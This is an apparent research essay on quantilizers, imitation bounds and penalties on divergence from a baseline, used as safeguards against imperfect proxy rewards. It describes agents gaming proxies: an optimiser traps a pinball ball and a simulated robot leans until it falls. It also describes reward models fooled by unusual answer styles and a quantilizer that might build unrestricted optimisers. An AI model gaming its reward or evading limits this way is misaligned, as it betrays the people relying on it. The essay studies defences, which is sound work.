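The main objection to Theorem 10 is that, by its standard, a nearly perfect copy of the human is no safer than an agent that ignores her altogether. In practice an agent has to learn the human's probabilities from examples, and it will get them slightly wrong. An imitator that picks the first action 50.1% of the time has an expected hidden reward of −0.002M, which has no lower bound, just like −0.02M.

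More data doesn't solve the problem. If the human chooses between two options with equal probability and a learner copies the frequencies it sees, the learner has about an 8% chance of seeing an exact 50/50 split after 100 choices and about a 0.8% chance after 10,000. The extra data makes the learner's estimate much more accurate but less likely to be exactly right. The absolute guarantee is minus infinity for any error above zero, and E_D[U] − k when the error is zero.

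Bounds for learned imitators avoid this by assuming a limit on how bad an outcome can be. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) shows that an imitator can fall behind its demonstrator over T steps by at most T times the largest possible cost of a single step. This bound is infinite if the cost of a step has no maximum.

A perfect imitator can also stop being one because of how people use it, as Carey later argued about language models. Given a prompt, a model produces text that might follow it in human writing, but people might almost never write that prompt themselves. If they would write it once in a million texts, the prompted model produces such texts a million times as often as people do. Carey describes the model as a quantilizer with a very low q, equal to the probability that a human would have written the prompt, and concludes that any guarantee is very weak.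 If hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, there is no guarantee.

Staying close to a baseline can also fail to help under less hostile assumptions. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) studies the common practice of penalising a trained model for its KL divergence from the original model, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio. The errors in the proxy reward are drawn from a probability distribution, not chosen by an adversary. If that distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are relatively common, then for some proxies the true utility goes to zero as optimisation continues, despite the penalty. This is far milder than an unbounded loss, but it also happens because a few errors can be enormous.

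One might defend Theorem 10 as a warning about what the baseline loss bound leaves out. The adversary's choice works only if the human trader's habits exactly balance the hidden gains and losses. If she had drifted to 51/49 herself, she would also have lost 0.02M. Human habits do drift, and an owner who trusts the trader this month probably also trusts her next month, when her frequencies will be slightly different.

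Suppose the owner assumes the same loss bound for every split between 49/51 and 51/49. The 51/49 agent is then safe by assumption, and M in the example can be at most 50k, because 0.02M must not exceed k. Imitation errors within that range would no longer matter. But the owner now has to justify the bound for every split in the range, including those the human may never have shown.

Any usable bound for an inexact imitator needs an additional assumption of this kind about the hidden reward, but the assumption can restrict gains alone. If the owner can rule out hidden gains and keeps the original loss bound, the 50.1% imitator's expected hidden loss is at most 1.002k, however large the loss on a single action is.

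## Sampling from the better part of human behaviour: the quantilizer bound

If the owner can bound the hidden gains, an agent can deviate from the human and still have a guarantee. Taylor's quantilizer is the policy that takes the most advantage of this. It ranks everything the human might do by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction q, and imitates the human within that fraction. At q = 1 it imitates the human exactly, and as q approaches zero it settles on the highest-scoring action the human ever takes.

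### Building a quantilizer

For a short list of actions, the agent goes through them from highest to lowest proxy reward. It gives each action 1/q times the human's probability until the total reaches 1, and the last action included gets whatever probability is left. Actions with equal proxy reward can go in any order.

For the stock trader at q = 0.5, this doubles the probability of the crash to 0.02, of the large bet to 0.18 and of stock picking to 0.80, and reduces the probability of the index fund to 0. This is the same departure that guaranteed an improvement of 0.5 over the trader when k was 1.5.

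A realistic task has too many possible actions to list, but the agent can sample them. It might draw 1,000 actions from D, rank them and pick one at random from the top 1,000q. Or it could estimate the score that marks off the top fraction and keep drawing until an action reaches it, which takes 1/q draws on average. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* recommends a similar construction, in which a model trained to imitate its data produces samples on the condition that they score well. (Best-of-N sampling, which takes the highest scorer of N draws, is a close relative with a bound of its own.)

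Sampling is practical when q is 0.1 but not when it is one in a trillion. An agent with a very small q would have to search for good actions and still choose them with the right probabilities, and it is unclear how to train one to do that. A comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

### The bound

Let c be the highest hidden reward that any action can have. (In the previous section, c was the largest possible hidden loss. Here it limits gains.) Taylor's original case is c = 0. Carey's Theorem 5 extends her result to any c from zero upwards:

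E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − (1/q − 1)c,

where Q is the quantilizer's policy.

The proof uses each action's shortfall, c − I(a), which is how far its hidden reward falls below the ceiling c. This shortfall is never negative. The human's average shortfall is at most k + c by the baseline loss bound. The quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the human does, so its average shortfall is at most (k + c)/q. Its expected hidden reward is therefore at least c − (k + c)/q, which equals −k/q − (1/q − 1)c.

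When c = 0, the quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q. MIRI gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected loss is at most 10 times the baseline's, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected loss is at most 100 times the baseline's. The bound covers a single draw, so an agent that quantilizes again at every step of a long task needs a separate analysis.

Allowing hidden gains, where an action is better than its proxy reward by up to c, is equivalent to increasing k by c. Adding c to every proxy reward and subtracting it from every hidden reward leaves the true rewards unchanged and makes every hidden reward zero or negative, as in Taylor's case, but the human's expected hidden loss can then be as large as k + c.

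### Why no other policy has a better guarantee

Take any policy S that only uses actions the human takes, and find the action where its density ratio is highest. Call that ratio r. The adversary gives every other action a hidden gain of c and puts a loss on this one, just large enough to bring the human's average hidden reward down to −k. The policy's expected hidden reward then comes to

−kr − (r − 1)c,

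which is the quantilizer's worst case with 1/q in place of r. In the printed proof, Carey writes S instead of D when he checks the human's average, but the slip does not affect the result.

The worst-case hidden reward of a policy therefore depends only on its highest density ratio, so two policies with the same highest ratio can differ only in proxy reward. To collect as much proxy reward as possible without exceeding a given ratio, an agent should raise the probability of the best-scoring action to the limit, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to one. The quantilizer does this, so for every policy, some quantilizer has a guarantee at least as good (Theorem 6). A policy that uses an action the human never takes has no guarantee.

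The stock-picking agent and the 0.5-quantilizer both have a highest density ratio of 2, but the agent's expected proxy reward is 4.8 and the quantilizer's is 6.0. With c = 0, the quantilizer's guarantee is therefore better by 1.2 whatever k is. Under the hidden rewards in the original table, however, the stock-picking agent has a true reward of 2.8 and the quantilizer only 2.0, because the quantilizer causes twice as many crashes as the trader. The two rankings differ because the theorem compares policies by their worst cases, and the table happens to be the quantilizer's worst case.

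Discarding the very top of the ranking as well as the bottom would avoid the crash but weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer that gave its 2% chance of a crash to the index fund would have a true reward of 5.04 under the original table. But at k = 1.5 its guarantee would be 2.04, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary quantilizer and 2.5 for exact imitation. The adversary can attach all of the hidden loss to stock picking or large bets instead of the crash, and the agent then gives up a profit of 50 without avoiding any of the loss. According to a reply to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, cutting off the top can be optimal under a different assumption, on which the proxy becomes unreliable more quickly. The baseline loss bound contains no such information. An owner who knows that crashes are bad can lower the proxy reward for crashes.

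The quantilizer's guarantee also depends on choosing actions at random. An agent could instead subtract points for rare actions and then take the one with the highest total, U(a) + β log D(a), where β sets the size of the penalty. For the trader's four options (with natural logarithms), this agent crashes the market every month if β is below about 12.3 and buys the index fund every month if β is higher. No value of β makes it pick stocks. Always buying the index fund guarantees 2 − 2k, which is worse than imitation for every k. The problem is worse with a continuum of actions, as Carey points out, because the human then has zero probability of taking any particular one, so an agent that settles on a single action has no guarantee.

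### When departing pays

Exact imitation guarantees E_D[U] − k. Subtracting this from the quantilizer's guarantee gives the condition for a worthwhile departure:

E_Q[U] − E_D[U] > (k + c)(1/q − 1).

The left side is the additional proxy reward, and the right side is the additional hidden loss the owner risks. The absolute guarantee and regret against the human agree here because the hidden rewards that are worst for the quantilizer also give the human exactly −k. The difference between the two guarantees is therefore also the quantilizer's guaranteed lead over the human.

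A different way of writing the condition makes it easier to use. The human's behaviour is a mixture of the part the quantilizer keeps and the part it discards, in the proportions q and 1 − q. Let B stand for the discarded part. Then E_D[U] = q E_Q[U] + (1 − q) E_B[U], and substituting this into the condition reduces it to

E_D[U] − E_B[U] > k + c.

So discarding part of the human's behaviour pays if that part scores worse than her average by more than k + c. With q just below 1 the agent discards only her lowest-scoring action, which makes the left side as large as it can be. Some q below 1 therefore beats imitation exactly when

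E_D[U] − min U > k + c,

where the minimum covers only actions that the human sometimes takes.

The trader averages 4 and her lowest-scoring option, the index fund, earns 2. With c = 0, a departure can therefore beat imitation only if k is below 2, the same threshold as in the general test. A 0.1-quantilizer also discards all her stock picking. The behaviour it discards averages about 2.9, so it beats imitation only if k is below about 1.1.

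Carey had already written in *When to use quantilization* that quantilizing is best if there are actions that are "pretty common but substantially outperform imitation", and that otherwise imitation is best. The threshold makes this condition numerical and shows that the human's worst-scoring actions are the ones to check. Suppose a worker does a job properly four times in five, for a score of 1, and botches it the fifth time, for a score of 0. Her average is 0.8, so an agent that copies only the proper jobs is sure to improve on her for any k + c below 0.8, even though she has no brilliant options for it to exploit.

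The size of the guaranteed improvement is a separate matter. It equals

(1/q − 1)(E_D[U] − E_B[U] − k − c).

If the worker botched only one job in a thousand, the threshold would rise to 0.999, but an agent's largest guaranteed gain would be about 0.001.

Even small hidden gains can use up the margin. At k = 1.5 the trader's owner has only 0.5 to spare, so if any action might be worth half a point more than its profit, no departure has a better guarantee than imitation. Half a point is a quarter of what the index fund earns. As c grows without limit, no human behaviour can pass the threshold, so again only exact imitation has a guarantee.

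### Choosing q when scores are evenly spread

Suppose the human is equally likely to get any proxy reward between 0 and 1, hidden gains are impossible, and k = 0.02. The top fraction q of her behaviour averages 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

| q | Expected proxy reward | Largest expected hidden loss | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
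| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2.00 | −1.005 |

A large q keeps too many mediocre actions, while a small q lets the adversary concentrate the hidden loss on the few that remain. The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k) = 0.2, where it is 0.80, compared with 0.48 for imitation. Every q between 0.04 and 1 beats imitation.

Most of the available gain in proxy reward comes from the first reductions in q. Lowering q from 1 to 0.2 raises the expected proxy reward by 0.40 and the possible hidden loss by 0.08. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected proxy reward by only 0.045 but the possible hidden loss by 1.8.

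With the best q, the guarantee is 1 − √(2k). The best q rises with k until it reaches 1 at k = 0.5. When k is 0.5 or more, imitation (q = 1) is best. This matches the threshold, since the human's average score is 0.5 above her lowest.

### What happened when Carey tried it

In 2019 Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games that he had altered so that the proxy reward differed from the true reward.

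| Task | Human episodes | Proxy reward | True reward | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Length of the episode plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | Trapped the ball there |

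Carey played Mountain Car himself, split the Hopper games with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from an existing dataset. For each task, he trained an imitator on all the episodes by behavioural cloning, in which a neural network learns to predict what the human did in each situation. He trained the quantilizers the same way, but only on the fraction q of episodes with the highest proxy reward. For comparison, he also trained a reinforcement learning agent on each task to maximise the proxy. He reports results for q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although he mentions only values from 0.125 to 0.5 when describing the method.

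The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the optimiser in all three games, but they didn't consistently beat the imitator. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer was substantially better than the imitator, while those with a larger q were hardly better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous.

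Carey had expected the best results in Video Pinball. It was the only one of the three games with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward is a penalty and can't be positive. He names two sources of error that the theorem leaves out. The agents learned from a sample of human play rather than from D itself, and they only approximated the policy they were supposed to follow.

The pinball results suggest that these errors were large. A true quantilizer's expected proxy reward cannot fall as q gets smaller, and it normally rises. Carey's agents earned more proxy reward at smaller q in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in Video Pinball. The pinball agents evidently did not reproduce the better games they had learned from, so their results are weak evidence about the bound, which applies only to agents that do. Shortage of data may be part of the reason, since the top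 1% amounts to about 38 episodes in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball.

The quantilizer probably did well in Hopper for a reason unrelated to the guarantee. Among the human players, leaning forward correlated with a higher true reward, so the episodes with the most lean were also better episodes. This is encouraging for practice, since many proxies track the goal over the range of ordinary behaviour. But it doesn't test a worst case, and Carey doesn't report a value of k for any of the games, so we can't compare a measured loss with it.

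An earlier experiment had no human baseline. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues placed agents on a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each. One further tile appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. A standard learning agent spent almost all its time on the false tile. The quantilizing agent's apparent reward was about as high, but its true reward was much higher, with much more variation between runs. Such variation is expected from an agent that picks at random among tiles that look good. With one goal tile and one false tile, it would choose correctly half the time, and with four goal tiles, four times in five. The best setting for the agent also changed with the number of goal tiles, which a designer would not normally know.

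Later tests of quantilizers as such are hard to find.

### Four conditions for using one

Carey's *When to use quantilization* sets out the conditions a real task would have to meet for quantilization to be useful. Doing better than the human by some small factor 1/q must be enough. Everything important that the human knows must be in either the proxy reward or the demonstrations. The agent must not make enormous unseen benefits rarer. The proxy reward must also vary enough across the human's behaviour to make departing from it worthwhile.

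Three of these correspond to quantities in the bound. Whatever the human left out of both the instructions and the demonstrations increases k, and unseen benefits increase c. The last condition is the threshold, which requires her average score to exceed her lowest by more than k + c.

The remaining condition, about the factor 1/q, limits what a quantilizer is good for. A quantilizer makes no action, good or bad, more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the human baseline. If a human researcher has one chance in a billion of writing down a cure for a disease, a 0.01-quantilizer has at most one chance in ten million. Quantilizing therefore suits jobs that people already do well some of the time.

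### Where k and q come from

The owner has to know k to choose the best q. The table below shows how the trader's owner fares if she estimates k and then picks the q with the best guarantee, assuming no hidden gains. The true k is 2, and the last column uses the hidden rewards from the original table.

| Estimated k | Best q for that estimate | Expected profit | Guarantee if the estimate were right | Actual expected true reward |
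|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 50 | 20 | −150 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14 | 9 | −6 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

With an estimate of 0.3, the quantilizer becomes the profit maximiser and crashes the market every month. Every reduction in q raises expected profit, so an owner who adjusts q based on profits will keep lowering it until something goes badly wrong.

The trader crashes the market about once in 100 months, so an owner who has watched her for 50 months has a 60% chance of having seen no crash. The owner could then easily, and mistakenly, conclude that k is close to zero.

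Overestimating k is safer for the owner than underestimating it. If her estimate is too high, the best q for that estimate still discards only behaviour that scores worse than average by more than the estimate, and therefore by more than the true k. The resulting policy may give up some of the available improvement, but its guarantee is never worse than imitation's. If her estimate is too low, the guarantee can be worse.

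How much an error in estimating k lowers the guarantee also depends on how the human's scores are spread. In the evenly spread case, an owner who estimates k at 0.08 instead of 0.02 chooses q = 0.4, and her actual guarantee is 0.75 instead of 0.80. If she underestimates k by the same factor, she chooses q = 0.1 and again gets 0.75. The trader's owner has much less room for error, because one very rare action scores five times as much as anything else, and the agent shifts towards it as soon as the estimate of k permits.

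She could instead decide how much expected hidden loss she can tolerate and divide k by it to get q. With k = 2 and a tolerance of 4, q = 0.5. This is a sensible way to express caution, but she still needs a value for k.

For some proxies, no q below 1 improves on the human. Suppose the human's scores are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but each point of proxy reward brings 1.5 points of hidden harm, so higher scores always mean worse results. A 0.2-quantilizer would have a true reward of −0.45, compared with −0.25 for the human. The fault here is in the proxy, and an owner who knew k would be warned, because k is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.5. The danger is that an owner who had also used the proxy to judge the human would believe that k is small.

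One proposed variant draws at random from all actions whose score is within some percentage of the best score. This avoids selecting mediocre actions when good ones are rare, but it removes the limit on the density ratio. For the trader, only the crash comes within 10% of the top score of 50, so an agent using that cutoff would crash the market every month. The variant makes more sense if the designer caps the score at a level that ordinary safe actions can reach. With profits capped at 4, stock picking would tie with the two riskier options, and an agent that chose among the three in proportion to how often the trader chooses each would be the 0.5-quantilizer.

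### Whether a quantilizer would remain one

An agent designed to accept any good enough result might get one by building an expected utility maximiser. MIRI replies that this is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If humans hardly ever hand a task over to a maximiser, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either. If a human has a one-in-a-million chance of performing an act, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of performing it.

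This reply is weaker when the human's job is to write software, because she may well build agents as part of her work, some of them quantilizers and some plain optimisers. A quantilizer ranks her possible projects by expected proxy reward and gives no extra weight to those that produce other quantilizers. The plain optimisers will tend to have higher expected proxy reward, so it will rank them at the top.

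The bound still holds in that case, provided k is right. A successor's hidden harm counts as a consequence of the action that created it, and the human's average harm already includes harm from the optimisers she would have built herself. But for a software engineer with access to powerful components, that average could be very large, and it would show up in her past work only if the optimisers she built had already done their damage.

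## Other limits on the hidden reward and the bounds they give

The baseline loss bound is hard to use when nobody knows k, but an owner may know other things about the hidden reward. She may be sure that no two actions differ in hidden reward by more than a certain amount, or she may have compared the proxy reward with her own judgement on a sample of the human's work. Each kind of knowledge restricts the adversary differently and leads to a different measure of how far the agent's policy has moved from the human's.

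The agent's lead over the human is the proxy reward it gains minus the hidden reward it gives up:

E_S[V] − E_D[V] = (E_S[U] − E_D[U]) − (E_D[I] − E_S[I]).

The agent can calculate the first bracket. The second is the hidden reward lost by departing from the baseline policy, and a regret bound needs an upper limit on that loss.

### Four measures of distance

- Total variation is the amount of probability that the agent moves from some actions to others, ½ Σ |S(a) − D(a)|.
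- The largest relative change is the maximum of |S(a)/D(a) − 1|, which is how far the density ratio gets from 1 on any action.
- The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared relative change, Σ D(a) (S(a)/D(a) − 1)².
- The KL divergence is Σ S(a) log(S(a)/D(a)), the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own actions. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat.

The table applies them to two agents. The first, the stock-picking agent, moves 40 percentage points of probability from index funds to stock picking. The second copies the trader 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, takes an action that she takes with probability 10⁻²⁰.

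| Measure | Stock-picking agent | Agent with a 1% freak action |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence | 0.39 nats | 0.40 nats |
| Square root of χ² | 0.85 | 10⁸ |
| Largest relative change | 1 | 10¹⁸ |

The second agent hardly departs from the trader when measured by total variation, but departs enormously when measured by the largest relative change. The two agents are about equally far from the trader in KL divergence. The relevant measure depends on what the owner can rule out about the hidden reward.

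### Four limits and their bounds

The last column applies each test to the trader, using the hidden rewards from the original table.

| What the owner knows about the hidden reward | Largest hidden cost of departing | Some departure is sure to beat the human if | The trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its values span a range of at most R | R × total variation | the highest available U exceeds the lowest U among the human's actions by more than R | 48 against R = 200 |
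| Its average size under D, ignoring sign, is at most ε | ε × largest relative change | U's mean absolute deviation from its median exceeds ε | 2.0 against ε = 2.0 |
| Its standard deviation under D is at most σ | σ × √χ² | U's standard deviation exceeds σ | 5.1 against σ = 19.9 |
| It leaves U and V positively correlated under D | less than the gain, for a small shift towards higher U | always | correlation of −0.83 |

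The trader fails all four tests, so none of these limits would guarantee an improvement on her. They don't require a value for k, because they bound regret against the human, not the agent's total hidden loss.

The bounds in the second column follow from the adversary's best reply. If the hidden reward has a range of R, the adversary gives the lowest hidden reward to every action the agent takes more often than the human, and the highest to every action it takes less often. The agent then loses R for each unit of probability it moves. With a limit on average size, the adversary puts all the error on the action with the largest relative change. With a limit on standard deviation, it makes each action's hidden reward proportional to the negative of that action's relative change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no other choice is worse for the agent.

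For the first three rows, the condition for departing comes from the general test. To make the human optimal, the hidden reward would have to cancel every difference in U between her actions, so it would be exactly as spread out as U. The owner can therefore rule it out when U's spread, measured the same way, is larger than the limit on the hidden reward. The first row also counts actions the human never takes, because the range applies to them too.

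A limit on the range is a strong assumption because the owner has to vouch for actions that nobody has tried. If it holds, the agent should move all the probability on any action that scores more than R below the top to the top-scoring action. Suppose the trader's owner wrongly believed that R was 40. Her agent would replace all the index funds and stock picking with crashes. This would supposedly guarantee a gain of 6.4 over the trader, but the true reward would be −135.6.

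The best departure under a limit σ on the hidden reward's standard deviation is much gentler. The agent multiplies the human's probability of each action by 1 + t × (U's distance above its mean, in standard deviations), where t is small enough to keep every probability positive. This raises expected U by t times U's standard deviation and lowers the expected hidden reward by at most tσ.

### Soft optimisation

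The owner can estimate a limit on average error by judging the quality of a sample of the human's work and comparing her judgements with the proxy. Jeremy Gillen bases a method on this in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023). He argues that an agent should have a measure of how reliable its goal is and should optimise only as hard as that reliability permits. The owner can then set the fraction q from a measured error instead of a guess about hidden losses.

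If the owner limits the average absolute error, the policy with the best absolute guarantee is always a quantilizer, as Gillen notes. The same holds for regret against the human, except that quantilizers with q between ½ and 1 are no longer needed. Any quantilizer that discards an action completely changes that action's probability by a relative −1, so its regret can reach at least ε if the discarded action had a hidden gain. The 0.5-quantilizer has a worst-case regret of no more than ε and earns at least as much proxy reward.

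Allowing hidden gains also makes it harder to justify departing from the human policy. When the human's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the absolute guarantee favours some quantilizer if ε is below 0.5, the same threshold as for k. For regret against the human to favour one, ε has to be below 0.25, which is the scores' mean absolute deviation from their median.

Gillen's own version describes the error differently. The proxy is a probability distribution φ over the true reward of each course of action, and its error is the log loss, −log φ(true reward), which is large when φ gave the correct value little probability. Held-out examples supply an upper limit B on the average log loss under the baseline. If the agent's density ratio never exceeds 1/q, its own average log loss is at most

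(B + C)/q − C,

where C is a constant that makes every loss non-negative once added. The adversary may choose any true reward within that limit, and the agent picks the policy with the best worst case.

In Gillen's toy examples, the resulting policy is sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes one that also cuts off the very top of the ranking. The difference comes from how much of the error limit the adversary uses up by lowering an action's value. Under absolute error, the amount used per point depends on how often the human takes the action, but not on how well the owner knows it. Under log loss, lowering an action's value uses little of the limit if φ is vague about that action.

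Say φ is a bell curve for each action, with a standard deviation of 1 for the trader's large bet and 100 for the crash. If both actions are equally frequent, lowering the crash's value from 50 to −50 adds as much log loss as lowering the bet's value from 10 to 9. An agent that ranks actions by these worst-case values therefore puts the crash last. Cutting off the actions with the highest proxy values is thus right when the proxy is least reliable for those actions and the agent has information showing this.

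The error is also hard to measure. Even if 1,000 held-out examples show no errors, errors could still affect 0.3% of the human's behaviour, because a sample of that size would miss errors that frequent about 5% of the time. Gillen assumes true rewards between 0 and 1, so the average error could then be 0.003. This is negligible for a 0.5-quantilizer, but a 0.01-quantilizer could fall 0.3 behind the human from this error alone. Without a limit on the size of a single error, a sample with no errors would not bound the average error, because the adversary could make one unseen error arbitrarily large. Bounds derived from theory instead of held-out data tend to be loose. Gillen gives the example of a bound of about 16% for a handwritten-digit classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%.

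### Low error, high regret

A reward model is a proxy that a designer trains on human judgements instead of writing by hand. Designers usually check it by measuring its average error on data like the training data. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when a low average error guarantees that maximising the learned reward produces a good policy. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below some threshold leads to a policy with low regret, measured against the best policy on a scale where the worst policy has a regret of 1.

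Every distribution that gives some probability to every action is safe if the error is small enough. But the required accuracy depends on the rarest action. When the situation never changes from one step to the next, the sufficient condition that Fluri and colleagues prove reduces to

average error < (probability of the rarest action) × (tolerated regret) / √2,

with the error expressed as a fraction of the range of true rewards. No condition of this form can be looser by more than a factor of √2. For an action with probability 10⁻²⁰ and a tolerated regret of 0.1, the average error would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻²². This is the second row of the table of limits applied to a maximiser, which can put all its probability on the rarest action and so multiply the error by one over that action's probability.

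Their example is a chatbot whose designers train a reward model to penalise helpful answers to dangerous requests, such as how to build a bomb. But a harmful answer can be written in very many styles, including one with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training examples look like that, so the reward model could wrongly give such answers a high score with almost no effect on its average error, and the trained chatbot might then use that style.

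Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least 1/ϵ bad policies, no two of which take the same action in the same situation, then no distribution of training data is safe at an error of ϵ. At an error of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough, because at least one of them must account for 1% of the data or less.

A penalty for leaving a reference policy gives only limited protection. Fluri and colleagues show that a sufficiently accurate reward model makes the penalised policy better than the reference policy, provided the reference policy isn't already the best one under the true reward minus the penalty. But for any fixed accuracy and penalty strength, the failure can still happen if the data cover some worst-case policy thinly enough. They stress that this is a worst-case analysis. They treat the training procedure as a black box and don't consider how likely training is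 to produce the harmful reward model, so the analysis can't be used to estimate how often real chatbots fail in this way.

### Why a limit on KL divergence is not enough

One comment on Gillen's post points out that nearly every penalty for leaving a baseline, including the common KL penalty, is optimal against some adversary. This optimality therefore matters only if that adversary resembles the errors of real proxies.

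For the agent with the freak action, the KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻²⁰) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.41 − 0.01 = 0.40 nats.

Its density ratio on that action is 10¹⁸. If the owner has only the baseline loss bound, the adversary can put the whole budget k there, and the agent's expected hidden loss is 10¹⁸ × k. A KL limit of 0.4 nats barely distinguishes this agent from the stock-picking agent, whose expected hidden loss is at most 2k, because KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the density ratio. Making the action a million times rarer under the baseline would add only 0.14 nats to the divergence but would multiply the possible loss by a million.

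A KL limit is sufficient under a stronger assumption about the hidden loss. For any positive number λ, a standard inequality gives

agent's expected hidden loss ≤ (KL + log E_D[exp(λ × hidden loss)]) / λ.

To use it, the owner has to limit the average of the exponential of the loss. The worst possible loss on an action can then grow only with the logarithm of one over its probability. The limit for an action with probability 10⁻²⁰ is therefore ten times the limit for an action with probability 0.01, whereas under the baseline loss bound it is 10¹⁸ times as large.

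*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows how a KL penalty fails when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed. The proof takes the outcomes whose error exceeds a high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. Suppose errors above t originally have probability 1/t³, a heavy tail, and let c = 10. The KL divergence from this change is about 0.02 nats at t = 10,000 and only about 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. An agent can therefore gain 10 points of worthless proxy reward while keeping the KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If errors follow a bell curve, extreme errors are so rare that the divergence rises with t instead.

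If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the paper shows that weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independence is essential here. The paper's counterexample has a true reward that follows a standard bell curve and an error with mean zero. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Almost every very high proxy score then comes from the noisy middle, so the average true reward stops rising however high the cutoff. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. Either way, more optimisation stops helping.)

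The same researchers tested two open reward models of the time. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The tests therefore found no way to get a huge score with a small divergence. Light tails alone are still not sufficient in practice, because earlier experiments had found that true performance falls when a model optimises a small reward model too hard. The researchers suggest that this happens because the error and the true reward are dependent.

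### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N actions from D and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it with language models, where each action is a complete answer. Its density ratio is at most N, because the agent can choose an action a only if at least one of the N draws produces it, which has probability at most N × D(a).

If there are only hidden losses, the agent's expected hidden loss is therefore at most Nk, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N. If the trader's agent takes the better of two draws, it crashes the market with probability 0.0199, which is 1.99 times the trader's own probability. Its expected proxy reward is 5.4 and its true reward is 1.5, compared with 6.0 and 2.0 for the 0.5-quantilizer.

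The comparison changes under a limit on standard deviation, because best-of-N's density ratio is seldom close to its maximum. If there are no ties, best-of-N has a χ² of N²/(2N − 1) − 1. For N = 10 this is about 4.3, compared with 9 for the 0.1-quantilizer. When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, best-of-10 averages 0.909, and a quantilizer with the same χ² averages 0.905. The better method therefore depends slightly on what the owner knows about the hidden reward, and best-of-N is easier to run.

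*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses best-of-N sampling for a reward model whose root-mean-square error under the baseline is σ. The loss from that error is at most about σ√N, which follows from the third row of the table because 1 + χ² is at most N. The paper also proves that the loss is this large in some problems, up to logarithmic factors. Increasing N raises the chance that one of the draws is excellent, but also the chance that the selected answer is one the reward model has badly overrated.

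Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can fall short of a good comparison policy by about σ^(2/3), while the best possible method falls short by about σ. If σ = 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. Both figures assume that the baseline produces the comparison policy's answers reasonably often.

To reach the better figure, Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm that penalises χ². It draws N answers, sets a cutoff from their scores, and then accepts a new answer with probability proportional to how far its score is above the cutoff. A separate parameter, β, controls the algorithm's caution, so increasing N only makes the calculation more accurate. In one experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. As the theory predicts, the new algorithm's accuracy didn't fall.

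The baseline in their bound can be the human or the original model, among other policies. When β is close to σ, the agent falls behind the baseline by at most a constant times σ. Such a bound limits the loss from deviating from the baseline but doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### Penalising chi-squared during training

A developer can apply the same penalty while training the model. An agent that maximises proxy reward minus a KL penalty multiplies the baseline probability of each action by an exponential function of the action's proxy reward. If proxy rewards range from 0 to R_max and the penalty has weight β, the density ratio can reach about exp(R_max/β). With a χ² penalty, the ratio grows only linearly with the proxy reward and stays below about 1 + R_max/β. For R_max/β = 20, this limit is about 21, compared with about 485 million under the KL penalty.

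Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use this to modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers ranked by people. Their version, χPO, changes one line of DPO so that the implied penalty includes χ² as well as KL. They prove that its shortfall against any comparison policy shrinks with the square root of the number of ranked pairs, and depends on 1 + χ² for that policy alone. They also construct a problem in which DPO's error shrinks only with the logarithm of the amount of data, whatever the weight of the penalty.

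They compared the two methods on a summarisation task, with three runs for each setting. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

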